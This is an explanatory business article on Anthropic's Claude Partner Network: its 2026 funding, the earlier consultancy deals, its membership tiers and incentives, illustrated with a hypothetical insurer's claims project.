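# Anthropic's Claude Partner Network and its $100 million commitment

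## Why does an AI company need partners to sell its model?

The Claude Partner Network is Anthropic's programme for consultancies and other firms that help organisations adopt its AI model, Claude. Anthropic launched it on 12 March 2026 and committed an initial $100 million to it for that year. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network*, the launch formalised consulting relationships that the company had built over about a year.

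Former members of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before offering shares to the public, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's model, Claude, is a large language model, software that has learned from huge amounts of text to read and write prose and computer code. Individuals can use Claude as a chat assistant, but most of Anthropic's effort goes into serving businesses. "We're primarily an enterprise company," its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an Indian television channel, as quoted in CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner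 Network In Channel Push*.

### Three ways to get Claude

An organisation can buy Claude directly from Anthropic, either by paying for staff subscriptions or by connecting its own software to Claude through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) and paying for what it uses. Spending varies widely between customers. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the S-1 that 11,900 customers had spent more than $100,000, while people who use the Claude Enterprise subscription for work other than coding spend an average of less than $75 a month each.

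Many large organisations already rent their computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all three act as cloud distributors by offering Claude on their platforms. The customer gets Claude on a bill it already pays, under security arrangements its technology department already knows. On Amazon's service, Bedrock, Anthropic remains the legal seller while Amazon sends the invoice (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*). Amazon takes one fee for the computers that run the model and another for distribution. Anthropic gets access to Amazon's customers, and to computing capacity without a long and expensive contract, though it pays more for that capacity. Amazon and Google carried 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of a confidential prospectus that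 Reuters obtained.

A customer can also hire a services partner, a consultancy or similar firm that plans, builds and sometimes runs the customer's Claude project. The consultancy does not own the model, so somebody still has to buy Claude through one of the other two routes, from Anthropic or from a cloud distributor. The Claude Partner Network exists mainly for these firms. The usual trade term, "channel partner", is less helpful because in Anthropic's accounts it also covers the cloud companies.

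### What a partner does: an insurer's claims

Suppose an insurer with 3,000 employees wants Claude to handle claims for water damage in homes. A manager can test the idea in an afternoon by giving Claude a policy, a claim form and a plumber's invoice and asking whether the policy covers the damage. Claude may well give a good answer. But the insurer still cannot use it to process claims, because Claude has no access to the policy database, cannot send payments and has no authority to deny a claim.

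So the insurer hires a systems integrator, a firm that connects new software to a customer's existing systems. Because claims contain bank details and sometimes medical information, the work starts with a security review to decide which data may leave the insurer's systems, who may read the stored exchanges with Claude, and what should happen if a claimant hides an instruction to Claude in an uploaded document.

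Next, the integrator links Claude to the insurer's old systems so that the model can find the right policy and prepare a payment. It may use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to data and tools. The insurer may keep policies in one database and payments in another, with some of it running on code that no current employee wrote. This is a common problem. Anthropic's *Cognizant will make Claude available to 350,000 employees* describes technology chiefs as facing thousands of applications on old code, a shrinking pool of people who understand them, and engineers who spend most of their time on upkeep.

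The integrator also has to write down the unwritten rules that experienced claims handlers follow. For example, the rules might let Claude approve claims below $1,000 on its own but require a person to handle larger claims and review any refusal. The integrator then tests the system on last year's claims, for which the insurer already knows the right outcomes. Finally, it trains the handlers, whose job shifts from reading files to checking Claude's reading of them. Consultants call this last step change management, and if it goes badly, the project can fail even when the software works.

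The example is invented but plausible. When Anthropic (2026) announced a collaboration with the Indian technology services company Infosys, it listed claims processing as one of the jobs for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Amodei argued in the announcement that there is a big gap between a model that works in a demonstration and one that works in a regulated industry, and that closing it takes knowledge of the industry. Anthropic says that Cognizant, an American technology services company, has since built a tool with Claude that helps insurance underwriters assess accounts.

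Anthropic and some insurers employ engineers who could do everything on the integrator's list. The difficulty is the number and variety of customers. The next one might be a hospital group or a telephone company in another country, with different old systems and a different regulator. ChannelLife's *Anthropic commits USD $100m to Claude partner push* (2026) noted that large organisations have internal requirements for deployment, compliance and organisational change, and that partners often act as intermediaries between them and the AI vendor. In an interview quoted in eWeek's *Cognizant Taps Anthropic's Claude to Power Enterprise AI*, Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, said customers know what they want to do and are looking for advice on how to do it.

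Smith and Amodei have a commercial interest in making this argument, but Adam Preset, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made a similar case to Channel Dive. He emphasized trust more than skill. He thinks Anthropic needs experienced partners because large customers already treat them as trusted advisers. The insurer may have worked with the same integrator for fifteen years but has known Anthropic for only one or two.

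In this example, the insurer makes two separate payments. It might pay the integrator $1.5 million for the project, all of which the integrator keeps. It also pays for its use of Claude. If it buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon keeps a cut of each $100 on the bill and Anthropic gets the rest. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) explains that Anthropic still records the full $100 as revenue and counts the cloud company's cut as an expense.

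Anthropic therefore earns money when the insurer uses Claude, not from the integrator's labour. The manager's afternoon experiment may bring in a few dollars, whereas a system in production, meaning one that the organisation uses in its daily work, reads every claim and brings in revenue for as long as it runs. The insurer might never put such a system into production without the integrator, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to spend money on another company's consultants.

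### What a partner programme is for

Business software companies have sold through partners for decades, and their partner programmes look much alike. The vendor trains the partner's staff and sets exams for them. It provides a website with technical guides and sales material, lends engineers for difficult projects, and lists qualified firms in a directory for customers. Vendor and partner usually do some co-marketing, running joint campaigns and events and often sharing the cost. Many programmes rank their members, and many offer deal protection, a promise that a partner who brings in a customer will not lose the sale to another partner or to the vendor's own sales team. Anthropic's programme follows the same general outline. Its public page, *Claude Partner Network*, lists training, technical support and "co-investment", and has a directory of services partners and a separate entry for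 the cloud companies.

One reason for a vendor to help pay for all this, even though consultancies earn the project fees, is that consultancies can choose between vendors. Accenture, one of the world's largest consultancies, announced its big Anthropic deal a week after a similar one with OpenAI, according to LexisNexis' *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption*. A firm with both deals can build its next project on either company's model. It will tend to recommend the one its people know, and free training makes it cheaper for them to learn Claude. The customer may have no strong preference, in which case it will buy the model its adviser recommends.

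Partners also let Anthropic expand faster. Hiring and training thousands of consultants itself would take years, and their work would earn far less per person than software does. The consultancies already have those people. Partners can also make customers less likely to leave, because once an integrator has built Claude into the insurer's claims system, replacing it means repeating much of the testing and retraining. The Next Web made this point about the network as a whole, saying that it aims at deployments that bring in recurring revenue and are expensive to move. That is good for Anthropic but less attractive to an insurer that may want to replace Claude in three years.

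### Anthropic's position in early 2026

Anthropic already had many large customers when it set up the network. On 12 February 2026, one month before the launch, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, including the new money. It reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion, which had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. More than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier, and the number spending over $100,000 had grown sevenfold in one year. Eight of the ten largest American companies on the Fortune list were customers.

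Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so $14 billion means that Anthropic was taking in roughly $1.2 billion a month. Because the company was growing so fast, this figure was much higher than its revenue for the whole of 2025, which was a little under $4.6 billion by 龙's account of the prospectus. The run rate also includes the part of each cloud sale that the cloud company keeps. By Anthropic's next funding round, the run rate had passed $47 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

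These figures weaken any simple claim that an AI company needs partners. Anthropic reached $14 billion before it had the network, and much of the growth came from a product that spreads without consultants. Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software on a programmer's instructions, had a run rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026, less than a year after its general release. A programmer can start using it the same day, but an insurer's claims department, a bank's compliance office or a health ministry cannot adopt Claude that quickly. The case for partners rests on customers like these, which have a lot of work that Claude might do but face many obstacles to using it.

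The Next Web also pointed out that Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had each spent years building relationships with the same consultancies. As evidence that it was winning anyway, Anthropic preferred to cite a rise in its share of the enterprise market from 24% to 40%. That estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns a stake in Anthropic, so it deserves some caution.

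### The deals before March 2026

Deloitte, the accounting and consulting group, was an early partner. It first allied with Anthropic at the time of Claude 3, several model generations ago, and expected to train more than 15,000 of its professionals, according to Enterprise AI World's *Deloitte and Anthropic Form Alliance*. The two companies announced a much larger arrangement on 6 October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network* (2025), Deloitte would give more than 470,000 people access to Claude, create a certification programme with Anthropic for 15,000 of them, and set up a "Center of Excellence", a team of specialists who write methods for Claude projects and support colleagues who run them.

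Cognizant followed on 4 November 2025, committing to provide Claude to up to 350,000 employees in its corporate departments, engineering and client delivery teams (Cognizant, 2025). It also planned to build Claude into the platforms it uses for client work, with modernising old code as an early focus and financial services as the first industry.

Accenture's multi-year agreement with Anthropic dates from 9 December 2025. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that tens of thousands of its developers would get Claude Code. Accenture created a dedicated unit, the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, of a kind it reserves for its most important technology suppliers. The companies also promised a joint product to help technology chiefs introduce Claude Code and measure whether it is worth the cost. Accenture's contribution to the product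 is what a consultancy thinks it sells: a way to calculate productivity gains, a redesign of how development teams work, and training.

The Infosys collaboration, announced on 17 February 2026, combined Claude with Topaz, Infosys's set of AI services, and covered telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and software development. The announcement did not include a headcount. Smaller or more specialised firms, including the consultancy Slalom and the government contractor Leidos, had joined by other means. Both appear in *Service partners*, Anthropic's directory for customers.

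The large numbers in these deals mostly count people who are allowed to use Claude, not consultants who install it. Cognizant's figure of "up to" 350,000 covers roughly its entire workforce, including corporate staff who never meet a client, and sets no minimum. Deloitte's 470,000 also covers all its staff, which the same announcement puts at about 460,000. Accenture's 30,000 is the number of people due to be trained, although CRN listed it beside Cognizant's figure as if both measured access.

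Access on this scale makes the consultancies important customers. If all 350,000 Cognizant employees had paid subscriptions at $75 a month, the upper limit Rijo reported for the average user outside coding, Anthropic would collect about $315 million a year. This is only a rough indication of the possible revenue, because none of the announcements includes a price and a large buyer would expect a discount.

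Training figures come closer to measuring what a consultancy can do for an insurer, provided the training has happened. Deloitte's training target of 15,000 appeared in both of its announcements, which suggests that such targets can go unmet for a long time. Cognizant's figure is a better check because it counts completed training. In the later announcement that described the underwriting tool, Anthropic reported that more than 30,000 Cognizant employees had completed Claude training, a little under a tenth of the number to whom Cognizant had promised access. Neither company disclosed how many of them were working on a client's Claude project.

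## What did Anthropic promise in March 2026?

Anthropic first presented the network to firms it already worked with, at an invitation-only Partner Summit in Carlsbad, California, on 11 and 12 March 2026. Anthropic (2026) described the guests as its "most strategic partners". The agenda for 12 March included talks by Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, on why partners matter, and by Steve Corfield, head of business development and partnerships, on strategy. It also included a video appearance by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. The afternoon sessions covered what makes Claude different and the training and marketing help that partners could expect.

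Anthropic published *Anthropic invests $100 million into the Claude Partner Network* on a Thursday in March 2026, three days after suing the US government over a dispute with the Pentagon. The short announcement lists some things that were available to partners the same day, some that were planned for later in the year, and some that Anthropic only hoped for.

### Where the money would go

Anthropic (2026) committed "an initial $100 million to this network for 2026". In CRN's *Anthropic Channel Exec Sees Channel Buildout As ‘Blueprint For The Future’*, Corfield stressed that the money was for that year and would not be spread over a decade. Anthropic also said it expected to invest more over time, but gave no amount or date. In October, it announced a separate $100 million for an academy that trains engineers at partners and customers, as Millward (2026) reported in *Anthropic Invests $100M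 Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency*.

Anthropic promised to give a "significant proportion" of the money it committed in March directly to partners. Part of this would pay for training and "sales enablement", which means teaching a partner's salespeople to explain Claude and answer customers' objections. Another part would pay for market development, which usually means finding customers and creating demand, but Anthropic also included helping customers' deployments succeed. The rest would pay for co-marketing.

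"Significant" could mean 30% or 90%. Anthropic also said the $100 million would pay for training courses and dedicated technical support, much of which it provides itself. A consultancy could not tell from the announcement how much of the total it might receive in cash and how much would pay for Anthropic's own courses and engineers.

Corfield's interview with CRN is the nearest thing to a public budget. He described three pots, each of "tens of millions" of dollars:

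- a marketing development fund, for launch events and for taking a product to a particular industry together with a partner
- sales development funding, to take a customer from nothing to a proof of concept (a trial that shows an idea can work) or a minimum viable product (the simplest version that people can use)
- a customer investment fund, to get customers from the trial to actual adoption

If "tens of millions" means at least $20 million, the three amounts total at least $60 million, leaving at most $40 million for training and everything else. This is a loose reading of an interview remark, but it suggests that most of the money was for winning and keeping customers, and less was for courses.

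Two kinds of funding could each lower the risk for the insurer that wants Claude to handle water damage claims. Sales development money might pay the integrator to run a trial on 500 old claims before the insurer agrees to buy anything. The customer investment fund might later cover some of the cost of training the claims handlers.

Later descriptions of the fund vary. In June, Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) listed partner training, dedicated technical support and shared marketing. In August, Corfield told CRN that Anthropic was using the money for proofs of concept, minimum viable products and the customer investment fund (*Anthropic’s Corfield On AI Skills, Partner Growth, Enterprise Adoption*). One fund can pay for all of these things, but neither list included amounts. Millward (2026) reviewed the programme's year in *Anthropic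 IPO Caps A Breakout Year For Its Claude Partner Network* but did not describe how Anthropic had spent the fund.

Anthropic has not published an amount per partner either. More than 40,000 firms had applied by June, and an equal split would give each about $2,500, less than 0.2% of the insurer's $1.5 million project. Anthropic therefore has to choose which firms to fund, and in March it did not say how it would do so. Firms that joined would get "immediate access" to a new technical certification but would only be "eligible" for investment. CRN and Channel Dive reported that this eligibility would apply as the programme grew, which suggests that firms could not expect a payment soon after joining.

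Members may know more than the public, because Anthropic keeps the details of all benefits in a Partner Program Guide in its partner portal. The public page for a June webinar, Anthropic's *Services Partner Special. The CPN Services Program, end to end* (2026), mentions marketing funds, credits for testing and a "Frontier incentive", again without amounts. That month Karl Kadon, who runs partner experience at Anthropic, said the company was still designing a payment linked to customers' results, according to CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives*.

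### What members received

Membership was free, and any organisation "bringing Claude to market" could apply from the day of the announcement. Anthropic has since narrowed eligibility. *Join the Claude Partner Network* requires applicants to be registered businesses that have at least ten employees, are in a country where Anthropic operates, and sell consulting, implementation or managed services. It directs companies that build their own products on Claude to the API instead.

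Members had access to a partner portal with Anthropic Academy courses, joint marketing material, and the sales playbooks that Anthropic's own salespeople use. A sales playbook typically covers which customers to approach, what to ask them and how to answer common doubts. Companies often keep such documents to themselves, but Anthropic shared them because Corfield wanted partners to be able to sell some offers without Anthropic's involvement. He told CRN that partners would handle all of Anthropic's business with small and midsize customers. That plan went well beyond the announcement, as did his estimate that the industry needed to train a million people.

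Anthropic also promised to list "qualified" partners in its public directory, but it did not explain in March how a firm could qualify. The listing may be worth more to a small consultancy than to Accenture, which customers can find without a directory.

### The starter kit for old code

The Code Modernization starter kit was the only item aimed at one kind of project. Anthropic described it as a starting point for moving old software to newer systems and for reducing "technical debt", the extra work that past shortcuts and outdated choices create. The announcement did not list the kit's contents. Anthropic said it was offering the kit because large companies ask for this work more than almost any other and because Claude is good at it.

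Suppose the insurer calculates its premiums with a program in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many banks and insurers still depend on. Working out what the program does is harder than translating it into a modern language such as Java, because nobody at the insurer knows everything it does. A discount for houses with a certain type of roof may exist only in the code, because the person who added it retired in 2004. The billing system may read the program's output every night, and a small change in the format would stop the bills.

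Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* recommends starting with a single component that has clear boundaries and moderate complexity. Claude Code reads the component and documents what it does, and engineers use the documentation to plan the change. They then replace the component in small steps, testing after each one and checking the result carefully. According to Anthropic's *Accelerate code modernization with Claude Code*, the tool can also map how the parts of a system depend on each other and find "dead code", which no longer does anything and doesn't need to be moved. For the insurer, the final check might be to run the old and new programs on the same 100,000 policies and investigate every premium that differs by even a cent.

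Anthropic argues that companies put this work off because reading and understanding the old code used to cost so much. IBM, which makes many of the mainframe computers that run COBOL, disagreed when Anthropic first made the argument in February. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*, IBM objected that moving code cannot reproduce decades of integration between hardware and software. IBM has business to protect, but its objection is fair. A bank's old program may rely on the mainframe to process millions of transactions overnight and to recover if the power fails, and a tool that reads only the program will not find those dependencies. Ashley, an analyst at Futurum Group, also argued in *IBM vs. Anthropic* (2026) that modernising an application involves more than converting it to a new language.

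That leaves plenty for a partner to do, though perhaps less than before. Anthropic's COBOL guide says AI automates work that "used to require armies of consultants". Corfield said integrators should charge for results instead of by the day, so that a firm does not lose income by finishing in weeks rather than months. Experienced firms may not have needed a starter kit. The consultancy Thoughtworks had already spent some 18 months modernising old code with AI, according to its *Claude Code and COBOL modernization*.

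### Five times as many staff

Anthropic also said it was increasing its partner-facing team fivefold. The new staff would include applied AI engineers to help partners with deals still under negotiation, technical architects to plan complicated projects, and people in other countries to support local sales. Corfield already had leaders for France, Japan and the German-speaking countries and was about to hire one in India.

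If the integrator were still competing for the insurer's claims project, an applied AI engineer might help it build a demonstration, test whether Claude reads handwritten invoices accurately, and find out whether a cheaper model could handle the simple claims. A technical architect would plan the whole system, including which databases Claude has to reach, what happens when the payment system is down, and how many months of work the integrator should allow for. The integrator needs such a plan to quote a price safely.

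Anthropic's job advertisements suggest that most of this help comes before the customer signs. One describes the partner solutions architect as a "pre-sales" role, working with systems integrators and cloud companies to increase the revenue they bring in. According to another, the architects' manager sets up methods for pre-sales work that partners lead. Some of the largest partners get more help. Corfield said that by August, applied AI staff were working inside the teams of several firms in the network's top tier.

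Public information doesn't show whether Anthropic has kept its fivefold promise, because the company gave neither a starting number nor a deadline. Growth from 20 people to 100 would meet the target, and so would growth from 60 to 300. In March, Corfield declined to tell CRN the size of the wider sales organisation. In August he said that Anthropic would always have a small headcount and intended to grow through its partners. It was still recruiting that month, and one advertisement, Anthropic's *Senior Partner Account Manager* (2026), sought someone to manage only one or two of the world's largest integrators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that the whole company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to its filing for the stock market listing, but that figure doesn't show the size of the partner team.

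Even a team of 300 could not give 40,000 applicants personal attention. Corfield conceded in March that the applied AI team would "only scale so far" and saw certification as the way to give smaller firms similar skills.

### Who runs the programme

The people in charge came from business software companies, especially Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers. Corfield joined Anthropic in November 2025 after nearly 11 years at Salesforce, the last three or so in charge of alliances and sales through partners. Phil Samenuk, who became head of partnerships in February 2026, had spent about 15 years at Salesforce, rising from a junior sales job to senior vice president. Michelle Tan joined as head of partner success in November 2025 from Asana, which makes project management software, where she had run the global partner programme. Corfield said she is responsible for the new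 programme. Smith, who recruited Corfield, had worked at Salesforce for eight years before moving to ServiceNow.

The programme Corfield described to CRN was much like the ones he and his colleagues had run before, although he said, "Nothing we do is the same." The similarity may well be an advantage, because a consultancy that already belongs to Salesforce's programme will know how to use Anthropic's, and Anthropic had only a few months to build it.

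### What a partner can hold Anthropic to

Anthropic publicly committed to a total of $100 million, but this gave no individual firm a right to a share. The mid-2026 version of the *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, the contract that members accept online, gives Anthropic sole discretion over whom to admit and at which tier. Anthropic "may" provide funding or other benefits, but these are "not guaranteed", and a firm that receives a benefit it was not eligible for must return it on request. The agreement also allows for membership fees if Anthropic introduces them.

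Anthropic can change or end any benefit, or close the whole programme, at any time. A partner that objects can leave, and leaving is its only remedy if a change to the terms seriously harms it. This matters most to a small firm that trains a dozen people and turns down other work because it expects support from the fund. The largest consultancies may be better protected, because any contract they negotiate separately with Anthropic overrides the standard agreement where the two conflict.

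## How do firms qualify, and what do they get?

For its first three months, the network had only one level of membership, and Accenture had the same formal standing as a consultancy with a dozen employees. So many firms had applied that customers could learn very little about a firm from its membership. On 3 June 2026, Anthropic introduced the Services Track, which ranks the firms that plan and build Claude projects for customers.

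Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing two days earlier. Karl Kadon linked the two events, telling the Wall Street Journal that a public company owes its shareholders a group of partners it can stand behind. "It's not necessarily something where just anybody can call themselves a partner," he said, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Updates Partner Program As Enterprise AI Adoption Grows*.

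Joining is still easy, but most members have not advanced far. *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Claude Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion* (Millward, 2026) reports that about 42,000 companies had registered by late August, but fewer than 2,000 of them employed certified consultants. More than 95% of members therefore had no certified staff, the first requirement for advancing.

### The four tiers

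The tier names have varied. In June, Anthropic described three tiers, Select, Preferred and Global Premier, above an entry level called Registered. CRN called the top two Elite and Premier in its report the same day. By October, a press release from Entelect (2026), a South African software consultancy, listed the four tiers as Certified, Select, Preferred and Global Premier. Certified is probably the new name for Registered, but Anthropic has not published thresholds for it. Firms that started at Registered had to commit to getting 10 people certified.

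| Tier | Active certified people | Customers in production | Public customer stories | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Select | 10 | 2 | 1 | None |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 | None |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across at least three regions | 15 | Joint business plan with named executive sponsors |

A certified person counts as active if their certification is current and they have used Claude in the past 90 days. Certifications belong to individuals, so a Select partner with exactly 10 certified consultants falls below the threshold if one resigns.

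A customer counts once the partner has helped it put Claude into production. For Select, this must have happened in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's announcement doesn't repeat that condition for the higher tiers, but *The Claude Partner Network Explained* (Drazdou, 2026) applies it to all three tiers. Trials don't count, so an integrator that tests Claude on 500 of an insurer's old claims gets no credit if the insurer then drops the idea. The partner doesn't have to build a new system, because Anthropic also counts "adoption and enablement work", such as teaching a customer's programmers to use Claude Code every day.

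The last requirement is a published story in which a customer vouches for the firm's work. This may be the hardest requirement for some partners, because banks often dislike naming their suppliers and a defence contractor may have many successful projects that it cannot mention in public.

### Reviews and the directory

Anthropic opened the Claude Partner Hub on the same day, a website where partners can check their progress towards the next tier. Anthropic updates the figures daily. Partners can also see the revenue, contract value, commissions and referrals linked to their work, according to Channel Dive. A connector lets them ask Claude for the same information, such as how many of their consultants hold an active certification.

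The Hub's public directory shows customers each partner's tier, certified team, customer deployments and public references. The insurer could use it to shortlist integrators, then look for customer stories that involve insurance. Nick Patience, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Channel Dive that verifiable figures help Anthropic avoid the "hollow badge programs" that other vendors run.

Anthropic verifies each firm's standing every quarter, but tiers change less often. It promotes firms on 1 January and 1 July, and added a review on 1 October for 2026 only. It demotes firms only on 31 December, after 90 days' notice and a chance to make up the shortfall. A firm that loses half its certified staff in February can keep its tier for another ten months, although customers should be able to see the smaller team in the directory. If Anthropic counts the 90 days back from 31 December, any firm facing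 demotion at the end of 2026 should have heard by 2 October.

Some firms announced their status well after the October review. CloudKeeper (2026), which helps companies reduce their cloud and AI costs, announced on 16 November that it had reached Select, and the cloud services company RapidScale (2026) made the same announcement on 3 December. Partners need Anthropic's written consent before issuing a press release about the programme, which may explain the delay. Anthropic may also admit firms to Select between reviews.

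The partner agreement lets Anthropic check what firms tell it by inspecting their relevant records, at Anthropic's expense, during membership and for a year afterwards. Anthropic can also expel a firm immediately for deliberately misstating its tier. It has not explained how it checks that a customer uses Claude in production. Anthropic can look at its own usage data if the customer buys Claude directly, but it may see less if the customer buys through Amazon or Google.

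### What a higher tier brings

Anthropic has published much more about the requirements than about the rewards. Firms with a tier pay less for their first attempt at an exam. The agenda of Anthropic's June webinar for services partners also listed tier benefits, joint selling with Anthropic staff, and deal registration. A partner registers a deal by telling the vendor about a customer it is pursuing, usually so it can claim credit for the sale later.

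Anthropic has not published how these benefits differ between Select and Preferred. Global Premier firms get clearer advantages, including the joint business plan and, for some, the Anthropic engineers who work in their teams.

For a smaller firm, the main benefit may be the tier itself. Kadon said it gives partners "a great deal of credibility" with businesses, according to PYMNTS. An insurer looking for a partner has probably never heard of most firms in the directory, and a Select label shows that Anthropic has at least checked some of a firm's work.

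### Paying for results

Anthropic rewards partners for bringing in new customers, but doing so does not affect their tier. Anthropic's *Become a Claude for Enterprise referral partner* describes an older scheme, in which a firm earns a commission if an organisation it introduces to Anthropic becomes a customer. The Services Track offers referral credit and deal protection for similar work.

A resale commission also depends on a sale, since the partner typically sells the vendor's product to the customer and keeps part of the price. The standard partner agreement gives firms no right to resell Claude, so a firm that wanted to would need a separate contract.

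In June, Kadon told CRN that Anthropic was designing an incentive, due to start later in 2026, for Claude deployments that "materially advance customer outcomes". "I don't want to reward inputs," he said. Anthropic has not said publicly what would trigger a payment, who would measure the outcome or how much a partner could earn. The "Frontier incentive" on the webinar's agenda may be the same scheme.

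The insurer's claims project shows what Anthropic would have to decide. Before the work starts, somebody would need to record how the insurer performs without Claude, for example that it takes nine days on average to settle a water damage claim. The parties would then agree on a target, perhaps five days with no increase in wrongly refused claims. After Claude had handled real claims for six months, somebody would measure again, and Anthropic would pay the integrator if the insurer had reached the target.

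Measuring the improvement is the difficult part. The insurer has the data, but it gains little from preparing a report so that another company can collect a bonus. The integrator would gladly prepare it, but has an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic can see how much the insurer uses Claude, at least if the insurer buys directly, but not how quickly it pays claims. Even with honest figures, the improvement might have another cause. If the insurer hired 20 more claims handlers that spring, it would be hard to tell how much of the four days to credit to the integrator.

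Anthropic may end up paying partners for usage, which would be much easier than paying them for results. In June it promised "rewards that grow as a partner's deployments grow", which sounds more like payment for usage. Rewarding usage can conflict with rewarding results. If an integrator moves an insurer's simple claims to a cheaper Claude model, the insurer gets the same results for less money, but Anthropic's revenue falls. Corfield told CRN in August that he wanted partners to match the model to the job in this way, but a reward based on the customer's spending would discourage them.

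Paying for results would also cover work that a sales commission misses. Drew Naukam, chief executive of the engineering firm Gorilla Logic, said many of the companies it talks to already pay for Claude and want help using it in their daily work (Sugue, 2026, *Anthropic names Gorilla Logic as Claude services partner*). Nobody can earn a commission for introducing those companies to Anthropic, but Gorilla Logic might turn unused subscriptions into a working system, which Kadon says he wants to reward.

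### How Making Sense reached Select

Making Sense, a technology consulting firm, became a Select partner in October 2026. It has 20 people with Anthropic certifications, according to *Making Sense joins Anthropic's Claude partner network* (Sugue, 2026). That is twice the minimum, so the firm could lose half of them and still qualify if the other 10 had used Claude in the past 90 days.

Making Sense built an assistant for its customer Doppler, a digital marketing platform in Latin America. The assistant reads a user's account data and drafts marketing campaigns, which the user can edit before sending. Doppler turns it on for every new account, and more than 4,800 accounts have access to it. The assistant is clearly in production, and it is also the subject of Making Sense's public customer story.

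Viallion, which makes automated trading software, is a less obvious case. Making Sense reorganised part of Viallion's engineering process around Claude Code, and the engineers kept using the new process after the consultants had finished. A narrow definition of deployment might exclude this work, because Making Sense did not deliver a system that runs on Claude, but it fits Anthropic's description of enablement work. If Anthropic counts it, Making Sense has the two customers it needs, and it may have others it has not named.

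To reach Preferred, the firm would need another 80 certified people, up to 13 more customers and up to two more public stories. The certifications may be the easiest part if it has enough staff, because it can pay for training and exams but has to find the customers and finish their projects.

Making Sense also reported results from the Doppler project. By its own account, 95% of the people who used the assistant came back to it over several months, and each interaction cost less than seven cents. The published requirements don't include such results, so a lower return rate would not have changed the firm's status as a Select partner.

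### What the requirements miss

The requirements for Select do exclude firms that only talk about AI. A consultancy needs people who have passed an exam and used Claude recently, two customers with working systems, and one customer willing to confirm this publicly. The insurer can phone that customer and ask how the project went.

But Anthropic counts successes without counting attempts. If one integrator completes both of its two projects, and another completes two of its ten and abandons the rest, this measure rates them the same because each has two customers in production. The insurer would want to know about the eight abandoned projects. A firm also chooses which customers to feature in its stories, and the share it needs falls as it moves up the tiers. A firm that just meets the minimum needs half of its customers to vouch for it at Select, a fifth at Preferred and 15% at Global Premier.

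The thresholds don't measure whether the customer saved money, how many mistakes the system makes or whether anybody still uses it a year later. Anthropic has not published a minimum deployment size either, so a tool that five people use to summarise meetings might count as much as one that handles every claim at an insurer, unless the confidential Program Guide rules this out.

Corfield seems aware of the gap. In August he told CRN that Anthropic was looking at deployment quality and asked how it could "bring in things like a customer success score". Salesforce, where he used to work, already uses customer satisfaction scores to judge its consulting partners. A satisfaction score would include customers who are unhappy with the work, though it would not measure savings.

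The tiers are also somewhat at odds with Kadon's objection to rewarding inputs, because they depend partly on the number of certified staff, which is an input. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* gives the count's effect on a firm's standing as a reason for supervising the exams and checking candidates' identities. These checks make the count more reliable, but a firm can still add certified people without serving its customers any better.

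### Do large firms have an advantage?

Anthropic applies the same requirements to a ten-person firm and a global consultancy. "Size doesn't lower the bar or raise the tier," it wrote in June. Because the requirements are absolute numbers, small firms have to certify a larger share of their staff. A firm with ten employees, the smallest that can apply, has to certify all of them to reach Select. Entelect, a Preferred partner with more than 2,500 engineers, needed to certify at most 4% of them. Accenture could meet the staffing requirement for Global Premier with about one employee in 700.

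In July, Drazdou, who advises on mergers, listed 29 of the network's services partners with their employee numbers from LinkedIn. Ten had fewer than 1,000 employees, so without hiring they could not have reached Global Premier even if everyone had passed an exam. Three had 16 or fewer, too few for Preferred. Corfield described the tiers to CRN largely in terms of size, with Select for smaller regional integrators and Preferred for medium-sized ones.

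Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* announced that Bain, the management consultancy, was joining at the top tier, Global Premier. Bain may already have had 100 customers using Claude in production, or Anthropic may have used its discretion under the partner agreement to choose a new member's tier. A smaller firm has no way to check which happened.

Counting people makes sense because a bank that wants to introduce Claude in 30 countries needs a partner with hundreds of trained consultants, and a firm of 15 cannot do the job, however skilled it is. But customers may read the tier as a measure of skill. Anthropic encourages this by saying that the tiers reflect "how deep a firm's Claude practice runs", whereas Kadon told CRN that the difference between them isn't necessarily proficiency. He mentioned reach, relationships and the ability to invest alongside Anthropic,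 all of which favour large firms.

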